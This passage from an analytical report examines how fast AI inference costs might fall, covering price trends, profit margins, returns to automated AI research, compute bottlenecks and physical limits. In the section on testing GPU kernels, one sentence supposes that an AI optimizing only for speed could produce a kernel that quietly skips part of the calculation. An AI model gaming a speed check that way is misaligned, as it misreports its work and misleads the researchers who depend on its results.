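Gundlach and colleagues give hardware its usual yearly gain and assign the rest to algorithms, including gains from software that works only on the latest chips. An operator who kept older chips would therefore not have received the full factor of 3. Using Epoch AI's newer hardware trend would have the same effect. It multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does 4-bit arithmetic at twice its 8-bit speed gets no extra credit for it. The benefit of 4-bit arithmetic is counted as software, even though an H200 can't provide it.

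The order matters in practice too. At about 200 tokens per second per user, newer software on the GB200 cut Rubin's per-dollar advantage over it from five times to about three, so GB200 users could get about 1.7 times as much per dollar without buying Rubin.

Training causes a similar problem. If a developer uses newly bought chips to train a small model for longer, the saving appears in the price data as the result of better algorithms, although it needed more hardware.

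### Margins and subsidies

Suppose a model costs $1 per million tokens to run and its developer charges $4. Competitors appear, and the developer cuts the price to $1.25. The price has fallen by a factor of 3.2 without any technical progress. Such a fall can't continue for long, because the margin soon reaches zero.

Du offers a possible example. In early 2025, DeepSeek sold its reasoning model R1 for $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du concludes that the high price of reasoning models reflected market power rather than cost. But R1's price shows only that one reasoning model was cheap to run, and o1 may have been a much larger model.

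Subsidies distort prices in the other direction. If a company sells below cost at first and later stops, its prices can rise while its costs fall. *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's blog post, suggests that OpenAI sold its flagship model below cost for a while, but it offers no direct evidence about OpenAI's costs.

Open-weight prices reduce these problems but don't remove them. Gundlach and colleagues excluded prices of zero, which they took to be promotions, but a provider can also lose money at a low price. Because they always used the lowest price, they were especially likely to include below-cost prices.

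The hardware trend is also affected by profit margins. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch AI bases the cost of a TPU on what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the cost of a GPU on what customers pay Nvidia, so some of the gap is Nvidia's profit.

### The best model keeps getting more expensive

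While the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell, the cost of running the top-scoring model at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark. This range is rough because Gundlach and colleagues base it on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

The price of inference can fall while the cost of setting a benchmark record rises. If each unit of inference becomes 10 times cheaper but a new record takes 100 times as many units, setting the record costs 10 times as much. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

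Some of the progress in test scores comes from spending more. Among best-value models, the ratio of right to wrong answers on GPQA-Diamond grew by a factor of 3.7 a year, but it only doubled each year when the cost of running the test was held constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference for AIME and SWE-bench Verified, possibly because developers improved those skills through reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run.

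Prices followed the same pattern in 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported in August that cheap and mid-range models kept getting cheaper while flagship prices held steady or fell more slowly. With a single announcement, OpenAI's most expensive model went from costing 5 times as much as its cheapest to 25 times as much.

The first human-level AI would start out as one of these expensive record-setting models. METR (2026) points out that reaching a fixed score has a finite cost only for a model that can reach it, so there will be no price history to extrapolate from. The closest parallel may be the highest-scoring group of models on GPQA-Diamond, whose prices fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest-scoring group. Gundlach and colleagues think greater use of distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may explain the faster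 fall, but competition may have contributed too. A laboratory that uses its own model for research pays the running cost, not the market price, so lower profit margins on tokens would save it nothing.

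## How much faster automated research could deliver software savings

Better algorithms have recently cut the cost of reaching a given test score by a factor of about three a year, while the number of staff at leading laboratories more than doubled each year. If AI could do the research, the workforce could grow much faster than laboratories can hire. How much this would speed up the savings depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find and how many chips researchers need to test them.

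### What more research has bought so far

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. They have already removed duplicated text from training data, for example, and can't make that gain again. Tadepalli estimates how much this slows AI progress by comparing two growth rates:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research input = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

Both rates are annual changes in natural logarithms. They correspond to efficiency growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year and research input by a factor of about 2.4. Half the weight in the efficiency figure comes from *The Price of Progress* and the other half from three estimates of training efficiency. Research input is the number of staff at leading laboratories, measured mostly since late 2022.

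With returns of 1.07, doubling the total research ever done makes AI 2.1 times as efficient (2^1.07). Ten times as much research makes it about 12 times as efficient (10^1.07), so a task costs a twelfth as much. But the 95% interval for the returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so ten times the research could cut the cost by a factor of about 3 to 330.

Software savings also let the same chips run more AI researchers. Each doubling of the research total takes twice as much work as the doubling before it. If the compute needed to run each AI researcher has meanwhile fallen by more than half, the larger workforce finishes the next doubling in less time than the last, and progress speeds up. The last column of the table shows this effect, assuming AI does all the research and the workforce grows only at the end of each doubling.

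| Efficiency returns | Fall in cost from twice the research | Fall in cost from ten times the research | Time for the next doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.4 times | 3 times | 1.5 times as long |
| 1.07 | 2.1 times | 12 times | 0.95 times as long |
| 2.52 | 5.7 times | 330 times | 0.35 times as long |

The research workforce has grown so fast that all past research equals only about 14 months of work at today's pace. Reaching ten times that total would take another ten and a half years at today's pace, or about a year with ten times the workforce. However, researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If ten times the workforce made progress only about three times as fast, the same twelvefold saving would take about 19 months.

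The upper end of the range is hard to believe. The calculation includes no physical limits, but serving software is probably within a factor of two or three of what installed chips can do. A 330-fold saving would therefore require models over a hundred times cheaper to run at the same ability.

The ratio also depends heavily on who counts as a researcher. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year. Using that figure would raise the returns from 1.07 to about 4.4. The two growth rates also cover different periods, because the price data begin in April 2024.

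For progress to keep accelerating, Tadepalli's full model also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations, and the efficiency condition is the weaker of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the data are too poor. If AI can already do all the research tasks, only the efficiency condition matters.

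### Why a fixed number of chips could slow research

A more serious problem with the twelvefold estimate is that chips in Tadepalli's model only run AI researchers, so experiments need none. Real researchers use chips to train and test models, and in the past they had more of them every year. Some of the progress attributed to extra staff in the ratio may have come from those extra chips.

An alternative in Tadepalli's appendix counts both. If computing makes up about two thirds of research spending and grows 3.7-fold a year, research input grows by 1.15 instead of 0.86. That lowers the returns to research to 0.80, so a tenfold increase in research cuts costs sixfold instead of twelvefold.

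A fixed supply of chips also slows the research itself. Suppose a laboratory gets ten times as many researchers but no more chips for experiments. If labor has a weight of one third, research goes 10^(1/3), or about 2.2, times as fast. Reaching ten times the past total of research would then take about three and a half years and yield the sixfold saving. If research needed no experiments, the same workforce would achieve a twelvefold saving in about a year.

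This version assumes that extra labor can always make up for some of the missing chips, and that running the AI researchers takes no chips away from experiments. The second assumption is probably false while human-level AI is still expensive, because a laboratory has to divide the same hardware between running the researchers and running their experiments.

### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

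How much fixed chips matter depends partly on where past progress came from. An earlier study estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given quality fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

The researchers first removed improvements from a small modern model, one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Combined with the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer that nearly all language models now use, they cut it by a factor of 7.9, although the individual savings multiply to 21.7. If an AI finds many small improvements, their combined savings may also be smaller than the individual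 savings multiplied together.

The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the amount of computation typical for notable models in 2023, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to Transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data contributes a further factor of 3.7. The benefits of these two changes grow with scale, and together they account for 88% of the gain the researchers can explain, measured in logarithms. The remaining improvements account for only the factor of 2.6 that Tadepalli cites.

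If computing stops growing, the gains from such inventions also stop growing, and new ones become harder to recognize. The better balance between model size and training data made almost no difference at the scale of the early experiments, so someone testing it on small models could have discarded it.

There are good reasons not to apply this directly to inference. Gundlach and colleagues count the arithmetic in training, which they note leaves out methods such as Flash Attention that make a model run faster without changing the amount of arithmetic. Much of what serving software does works this way. The extrapolation is also very long, since the largest model in their scaling experiments had 29 million weights and GLM-5 has over 25,000 times as many.

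By contrast, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 in seven years. That is a factor of about 2.5 a year, for a target that stayed small. The two results may be compatible, because the 700-fold gain includes the years after 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in training data. But the 700-fold gain suggests that researchers can still find large savings without ever-larger training runs.

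### Whether better thinking can replace experiments

With enough careful thought, researchers might need fewer experiments, because they could choose better ones, stop bad ones early, or learn more from small models. Economists measure how easily labor can replace chips with the elasticity of substitution. Labor can largely replace chips if the elasticity is above one, but if it is below one, adding labor without adding chips eventually stops helping.

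Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Each 1% fall in the price of computing relative to wages came with a rise of about 2.6% in computing per employee (an elasticity of 2.58), which suggests that labor can easily replace chips.

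They then measured computing by the number of experiments of nearly the largest size that a company could run, because useful experiments may have to grow as models do. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

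We can't determine from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was one third of training computing at every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The second calculation also holds training computing constant, so research computing can't vary either, and the estimate depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices. The same assumption also weakens the first estimate, but less severely.

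Davidson, one of the researchers behind the three feedback loops in the first section, argues that chips would not slow research much at first. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out his case using this formula:

research speed = (½ × chips^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Chips and labor both start at 1. ρ (rho) measures how easily one can replace the other and equals 1 − 1 ÷ the elasticity of substitution. If ρ is negative, adding labor alone cannot raise the speed of research above a certain maximum. Studies of other industries put ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15. In American manufacturing it is about −0.4, which implies a maximum of roughly six times today's speed.

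The table applies the formula with a fixed number of chips. Each entry shows how many times faster research would go than today.

| Amount of research labor | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | No maximum | 32 | 5.7 | 2 |

Davidson thinks the figures from other industries are too pessimistic. They come from settings where the ratio of labor to equipment varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. He also finds the implied maximum speeds implausibly low, such as AI software improving only six times as fast with unlimited superintelligent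 labor. Laboratories may also have several routes to better AI, and they need only one that doesn't depend on large experiments.

Davidson's most important argument is that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Critics reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count. He answers that the number of such experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet progress did not slow.

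That last answer is weak because the near-frontier experiments, though fewer, were each much larger than those before them. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this growth in scale produced much of the progress, so we can't tell from the past ten years what would happen if experiments stopped growing.

But the argument that experiments will need less compute is stronger for cutting the cost of running AI than for building more capable AI. A laboratory that wants to run today's AI for less money can keep the model's capability fixed, so any method that also makes training more efficient lets it run more full-size experiments on the chips it has. A laboratory building successively more capable models may need larger experiments each time, so it benefits less.

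The table also shows that the disagreement over ρ matters less at first than the wide range of maximum speeds suggests. With ten times the labor, research goes 3.2 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 2.4 times as fast if it is −0.4. Davidson considers values between −0.2 and 0 most likely, which would mean that a tenfold workforce speeds up research that needs experiments only about threefold. The value of ρ becomes important when the workforce is hundreds of times larger, which is unlikely while each AI researcher is expensive.

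Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year. Forethought calls these numbers very tentative. Inference could become much cheaper without such an extreme increase.

### What it takes to test a saving

These economic models treat AI research as one activity, but testing a faster program takes far fewer chips than testing a new model design.

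A new GPU kernel is the easiest improvement to test. The matrix multiplication that Davies and colleagues timed on an H100 took 736 microseconds, so a chip can repeat it a thousand times in under a second. The researcher also has to check the new kernel's answers against the old one's on many inputs, because an AI optimizing only for speed might produce a kernel that skips part of the calculation.

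Testing a change in scheduling takes a whole server and a recording of real requests, and testing a way to spread experts over many chips takes a rack. Rounding a model's weights to fewer bits usually takes hours, and the developer then has to test the model's ability. If a test takes 5 million output tokens, as FrontierMath did with GPT-5.2, a server that produces 10,000 tokens a second would finish it in about eight minutes.

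New model designs take much more compute to test. By the earlier estimates, training V4.1-Flash from scratch takes about 125,000 chip-days. A trial with a tenth of the weights and a tenth of the data takes a hundredth of that, or 1,250 chip-days, but it may not reveal an advantage that appears only at full size.

The next table is for a hypothetical laboratory with 20,000 chips for experiments. The times in the first four rows are rough assumptions, and the others follow from the earlier estimates of training arithmetic.

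| What the researchers test | Hardware for one test | Tests per day |
|---|---|---|
| A new kernel | 1 chip for 10 minutes | 2.9 million |
| Scheduling or batch settings | 8 chips for an hour | 60,000 |
| A new way to spread experts over a rack | 72 chips for an hour | 6,700 |
| Rounding weights to fewer bits | 8 chips for 6 hours | 10,000 |
| A new design at a tenth of the size | 1,250 chip-days | 16 |
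| Adding sparse attention to a finished model | 6,000 chip-days | 3 |
| A new design at full size | 125,000 chip-days | One every 6 days |

If 10,000 AI researchers each had one idea an hour, they would produce 240,000 ideas a day. The laboratory could test all of them if they were kernels, but only one in 15,000 if they were new model designs, even at the reduced size. More labor would therefore speed up progress on kernels almost in proportion, apart from duplicated work. For model designs, the researchers would mainly have to choose which few ideas to test.

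Changes to a finished model fall in between. Distilling V4-Pro into V4-Flash with a trillion tokens takes about as much compute as adding sparse attention, so this laboratory could do only a few full-length runs a day. But developers can often tell early that a run is going badly and stop it.

Automated research would probably find most of the savings from faster kernels and better scheduling quickly, and then slow down. These savings are the easiest to test, but they also have the nearest limit, because they can't take a chip past its roofline. New model designs and better training leave more room for savings, but laboratories have to ration the experiments needed to test them.

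### What laboratories report about their own research

By late 2026, AI was already doing part of this work, but OpenAI's agents did poorly on the part most relevant to inference cost. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. From August 1 to October 18, the estimated rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing inference and serving code, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

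Overall success rates are rising fast. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the increases may not be due only to better agents. The same caution applies to the 25%, since researchers may give agents harder problems in serving code than in monitoring.

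A success rate of 25% is more useful if a test can reject the failures automatically. If attempts succeeded independently, at least one of four would work 68% of the time, and at least one of ten would work 94% of the time. But an agent that misunderstands a problem once will probably misunderstand it again. Serving code also coordinates many chips, which is harder to test than a single kernel.

OpenAI's researchers find coding agents worth using. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values this use at the prices OpenAI charges customers. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, 62% more than in September. But part of such growth can come from switching to more expensive models, and using more AI doesn't prove that research is going faster.

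The number of experiments is a somewhat better measure. In August, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. But they also had more computing power, which The Rundown AI notes makes it hard to tell how much of the growth came from agents. The Rundown AI also reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

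OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing or 40% of its staff, which allows a rough estimate of how much the agents contribute. If computing has a weight of two thirds in research and labor one third, losing 30% of the computing cuts output by 21%, and losing 40% of the staff cuts it by 16%. The agents would have to raise output by about 19% to 27% to make up for either loss. With equal weights, the range is 20% to 29%. Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence, but they suggest a useful gain in research speed, not a severalfold one.

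Cunningham and colleagues reach a similarly moderate conclusion by a different method. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. They calculate that this would require research productivity to rise by at least 15% for every point that AI gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Reported gains among AI engineers suggest a rise of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. They consider this estimate rough and say the gain per point has been rising, so the threshold may not be far away. Below the threshold, AI could still speed up research, but the speed-up would fade without further growth in people or chips.

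Google DeepMind's statements are harder to reconcile. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. At the end of November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing abilities (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)). He also credited it for faster releases in an interview with the Financial Times, according to Faridi's *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

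Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI may do a growing share of the work while overall progress stays at its old pace. But the October report is better evidence about the pace of progress, because it included measurements and Kavukcuoglu's remarks did not. Neither source states how much AI has lowered the cost of inference.

### What AI-written code has saved

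Measured savings from individual pieces of AI-written code have been modest so far. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that uses a language model to discover better algorithms. Its discoveries cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. That is worth a lot of money to a large laboratory, but halving the training time would take 69 savings of that size. The saving is also in training rather than inference.

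The AI-written code for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip bears more directly on inference cost. It made only some parts of a model run 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast, so the gain for the whole model is smaller. If those parts had taken half the running time, for example, the whole model would run 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. OpenAI had not yet deployed the chip when it published these results in August, so the code had not made inference cheaper for any customer.

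## How far cost could fall before new hardware arrives

Suppose a laboratory builds the first human-level AI, and an hour of useful work from it (what a skilled person would get done in an hour) costs $1,000. The laboratory has a million GB200 chips, which cost about $2 an hour each, and it can't get more. All these numbers are hypothetical.

The whole fleet costs $2 million an hour. At $1,000 per hour of useful work, it does 2,000 hours of work every hour, using 500 chips for each. Because it runs day and night, it does as much work as 8,400 people working 40 hours a week.

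### The rules of the calculation

The cost on the existing chips comes to this:

cost per hour of useful work = $1,000 ÷ (serving factor × model factor × token factor × share of the fleet left for useful work)

**Speedups multiply only if they remove different waste.** Suppose a model takes 10 milliseconds per token for a single user, and half of that is fixed delays. A persistent kernel that removed the delays would double the speed. Speculative decoding that produced two tokens per pass would halve the delay per token but reduce little else, so on its own it would make the model 1.33 times as fast. Together they would only double the speed, rather than multiply it by 2.67 (2 × 1.33), because the kernel would leave no delays for speculative decoding to spread over more tokens.

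Serving gains stop at the roofline, so the serving factor can grow only to 1.5, 2 or 3, depending on how well the laboratory's software runs at the start and how close to the roofline it can get.

**Changing the model moves the roofline.** Suppose the chips run at a third of the roofline and better software brings them to two thirds, doubling their output. A new model that needs a fifth as many bytes and operations per token then raises the roofline fivefold. If the software still reaches two thirds of the new roofline, the chips produce ten times as many tokens as they did at first.

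The laboratory keeps a fifth of its chips for training, experiments and copies of the AI that work on lowering costs. Revenue from the other four fifths has to cover the cost of the whole fleet, which by itself raises the cost from $1,000 to $1,250.

A fifth of the fleet may not be enough to train a replacement from scratch. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumed that GPT-6, which did not exist yet, would take 10²⁹ operations to train. If training the human-level AI took that many, repeating it would occupy all million chips for almost two years, running at 40% of their 8-bit rate. Most early savings from changing the model would therefore have to come from quantization, distillation and conversions such as adding sparse attention.

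**New hardware counts only once it can arrive in quantity.** A chip whose design starts when the AI appears reaches most of its output after about 26 months if AI does all the design work ten times as fast, or after 40 months on OpenAI's actual schedule for Jalapeño. Building more factories takes even longer. The case leaves out chips that were already in development, which a laboratory would get sooner if it could buy them.

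### The combined timetable

Each cell gives the low, middle and high case. The factors in the first three rows apply to the existing fleet, and all factors count from the start.

| | 3 months | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software | 1.1 / 1.3 / 2 | 1.3 / 2 / 3 | 1.5 / 2 / 3 | 1.5 / 2 / 3 |
| Changed models | 1 / 1.1 / 1.3 | 1.3 / 1.5 / 2.5 | 1.8 / 3 / 6 | 2.5 / 4 / 8 |
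| Fewer tokens | 1.1 / 1.1 / 1.3 | 1.2 / 1.4 / 1.6 | 1.4 / 1.7 / 2 | 1.5 / 2 / 2.5 |
| **Cost per hour, existing chips** | $1,030 / $790 / $370 | $620 / $300 / $100 | $330 / $120 / $35 | $220 / $78 / $21 |
| New chips | None | None | 1 / 1.5 / 3 | 1.5 / 2.25 / 9 |
| More factory output | None | None | 1 / 1 / 1.4 | 1 / 1.2 / 1.4 |
| **Cost per hour, newest chips** | – | – | $330 / $82 / $8 | $150 / $29 / $1.70 |

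The factors for new chips are based on the assumption that each generation cuts cost by about as much as Rubin did over the GB200, a factor of 1.5 at ordinary speeds and 3 at high speeds. In the middle and high cases, a second generation arrives by year five. The factory factor of 1.4 is roughly what buyers would save if memory makers' profit margins fell back to their 2025 level. The average cost across the fleet would fall more slowly than the last row shows, because the laboratory would keep using many of its old chips.

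In the low case, the AI costs slightly more after three months than at the start, because research uses a fifth of the chips and has not yet saved enough to offset that. In the high case, software alone takes less than a year to bring the cost below $120 an hour, the figure Ord gives for a software engineer. The middle case takes about three years to reach that level on the existing chips, and the low case doesn't reach it in five years even with new chips.

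Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns to research gives roughly these software totals if research runs at today's pace in the low case, three times that pace in the middle case and ten times that pace in the high case.

The middle case assumes costs will fall more slowly than they have recently, because it holds the pace of research constant, whereas laboratories had been adding staff and chips every year. Algorithms have recently cut costs about threefold a year, which would bring $1,000 down to $37 after three years, close to the high case.

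### Which assumption changes the answer most

The next table starts from the middle case and changes one assumption at a time, from its low value to its high value. For the fleet, the share kept for research goes from 40% to 10%.

| Assumption changed | Cost after 1 year | Cost after 5 years, newest chips |
|---|---|---|
| None (middle case) | $300 | $29 |
| Serving software | $460 to $200 | $39 to $19 |
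| Changed models | $340 to $180 | $46 to $14 |
| Fewer tokens | $350 to $260 | $39 to $23 |
| Share of fleet kept for research | $400 to $260 | $39 to $26 |
| New chips | – | $43 to $7 |
| More factory output | – | $35 to $25 |

Serving software matters most in the first year. By the fifth year it matters less than new chips or changed models, because it has long since reached its limit.

All the software factors depend on how much a given amount of research achieves, which is more uncertain than any row of the table. If research goes three times as fast as today, Tadepalli's interval for the returns to research implies a cost between $50 and $710 after one year. In Tadepalli's own model, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress could keep accelerating on fixed hardware, while learning all the other inputs together would remove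 24%. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that some estimates of training efficiency could change by nearly a factor of ten if the statistical assumptions behind them were relaxed.

The price of the AI also limits how fast the research can start. If the laboratory has 1,000 human researchers working 40 hours a week, 238 copies of the AI running continuously could match them. At $1,000 an hour, those copies would take 12% of the fleet. A workforce ten times the original size would need over 2,100 copies, more than the whole fleet can run. Once the cost has fallen to $100 an hour, those copies would take only 11% of the fleet.

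The high case is therefore hard to reach in the first three months unless cheaper models can do much of the work, such as writing and testing kernels.

### Published estimates of the total headroom

The example stops after five years, when costs may still be far from any physical limit. In what it called a rough research note, Forethought estimated how far AI could progress before reaching such limits. It measured progress in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute, where halving the computation needed counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

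Forethought estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude. It starts from an estimate that a human brain does about 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime. The 10²⁹ operations assumed for GPT-6 are 100,000 times as many, which gives five orders of magnitude if each operation is equally useful. Forethought then adds 4 to 10 more for ways to learn better than a brain does, such as studying more, using better data and avoiding biological constraints. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

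**Chip technology could improve by about 2 orders of magnitude with current methods, and by about 6 in all.** The lower figure comes from a calculation of the least energy that today's type of chip could use for transistor switching, signals along wires, and leakage. *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) found room for a further 50- to 1,000-fold improvement in energy efficiency, with a central estimate of about 200-fold.

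The higher figure comes from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At that limit, a joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Forethought assumes 10 erasures per operation, so a joule could power 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, about three million times as many as today. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle allow even more operations per joule.

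Forethought estimates that chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude on Earth. It estimates that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and allows a factor of 100 for using a larger share of the supply and 3,000 for more solar power, which together give a factor of 300,000. Capturing all the sun's energy from space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

These figures don't estimate how much cheaper inference could become. The 12 orders of magnitude for software cover only training efficiency. A method that trained the same model with a millionth of the computation wouldn't change the cost of running it, although the laboratory could use the method to train models that are cheaper to run. The chip figures measure energy per operation, but chips spend most of decode waiting for data from memory. If electricity were a tenth of the cost of running a chip,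 even free electricity would save only 10%. Producing more chips would mainly increase the amount of work they could do rather than reduce its cost.

The brain can also serve as a rough benchmark for inference. 10²⁴ operations spread over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, come to 10¹⁵ per second. A Blackwell chip can do about 4.5 times as many at 8 bits, so an AI as efficient as the brain would need less than a quarter of a chip and cost about 44 cents an hour. The AI in the example uses 500 chips, so it could become more than 2,000 times cheaper before it matches the brain's efficiency.

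Counting memory traffic instead of arithmetic gives a much smaller gap. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* notes that GPUs do 100 to 1,000 times as many operations as memory accesses, and puts a brain's lifetime of learning at 10²³ to 10²⁵ bytes of memory traffic, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ bytes per second over the same billion seconds. A Blackwell chip reads about 8 × 10¹² bytes per second, so matching the brain would take between 12 and 1,250 chips. By this measure, the AI in the example could get at most about 40 times cheaper before it matched the brain, and it might already be more efficient than the brain. But with batching, an AI could cost less than this comparison suggests.

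The consultancy Gartner (2026) forecasts that inference on a model with a trillion weights will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025, because of better chips, infrastructure and model design. That is a factor of at least ten in five years, or about 1.6 a year. Gartner holds the model's size fixed, not its ability, so the forecast leaves out the saving from replacing a large model with a smaller one that is just as good.

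### What critics dispute

The weakest part of the software estimate is the 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain, a range that comes from the paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* In an online discussion of the paper, a critic asked why better learning algorithms should add a factor of 3 to 30 instead of 300 or three million. The critic argued that known physical limits hardly restrict the number, and that the paper's mathematics could make readers too confident in what are mostly guesses.

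Davidson conceded much of this and agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the paper's simulations suggest. He had asked people with relevant expertise to guess the size of each possible gain. The guesses added up to between 4 and 12 orders of magnitude, and the paper lowered the upper end to 10 because some gains might overlap.

He maintains that the estimates still provide some evidence. Ten orders of magnitude is more than many technologies have gained in efficiency, so he thinks there is a good chance that returns to research would fall too low to sustain acceleration before AI got that far. The same argument implies that the physical limit matters little in the first few years, since research could slow long before reaching it.

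Other critics, whom Forethought quotes, expect a slowdown much earlier. They conclude from the estimate for American manufacturing that software progress on fixed hardware would stop accelerating after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. A tenfold gain would bring the cost in the example to $125 an hour.

One case suggests that scarce hardware doesn't prevent large savings. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* points to DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek developed while export controls limited its access to advanced chips. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on less powerful chips, compared with 30.8 million for Llama 3.1 405B. But developers with a fixed stock of chips might miss advances that help only at larger scale.

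In an intermediate outcome that Davidson and colleagues consider fairly plausible, software progress is rapid for about three orders of magnitude, then slows, and further progress needs better chips and more factories. If all of the software progress applied to inference, the AI in the example would cost about $1 an hour before any new hardware arrived. That is much less than in the high case, but the three orders of magnitude are a gain in effective compute in general, and only part of that gain would make an existing ability cheaper to run.

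### Cost per task and total capacity

A fixed fleet of chips costs the same however much work it does, so halving the cost per task doubles the amount of work. In the middle case, the laboratory's million chips do as much useful work as 8,400 full-time employees at the start. The same chips do the work of about 28,000 after one year and about 69,000 after three.

Adding chips increases the total amount of work done without making each task cheaper. If the laboratory doubled its fleet at the same price per chip, it would do twice as much work for twice the money. Companies are adding chips and cutting the cost of each task at the same time. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. If the cost of a task also fell by a factor of three each year, the amount of work that spending buys would grow twelvefold a year.

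The supply of electricity can limit inference capacity even when money doesn't. Ma and Patterson therefore recommend judging inference hardware by data-center capacity and system power as well as by cost. A chip that costs the same per token but produces twice as many tokens per megawatt would double the output of a data center limited by power.

The price users pay depends on demand as well as cost. Suppose employers would buy 10,000 hours of the AI's work every hour at a price of $500. After a year of software savings, the laboratory in the middle case can supply about 6,700 hours at a cost of $300 each, so it can charge more than $500 and still sell them all. The price would move closer to the cost only if the laboratory increased capacity further or a competitor offered a similar AI.

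A chip shortage can raise rents enough to cancel a saving from software. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100 rose from $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, while providers had no chips left to rent on demand. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 an index of transactions stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the contracts may differ, but a rise from $1.70 to $2.74 would cancel a 1.6-fold gain from software.

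Rents can also fall quickly. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports that by the end of November, sellers suddenly had more Nvidia servers than they could rent out or sell, and rental rates were falling. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers also described AI startups quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed.
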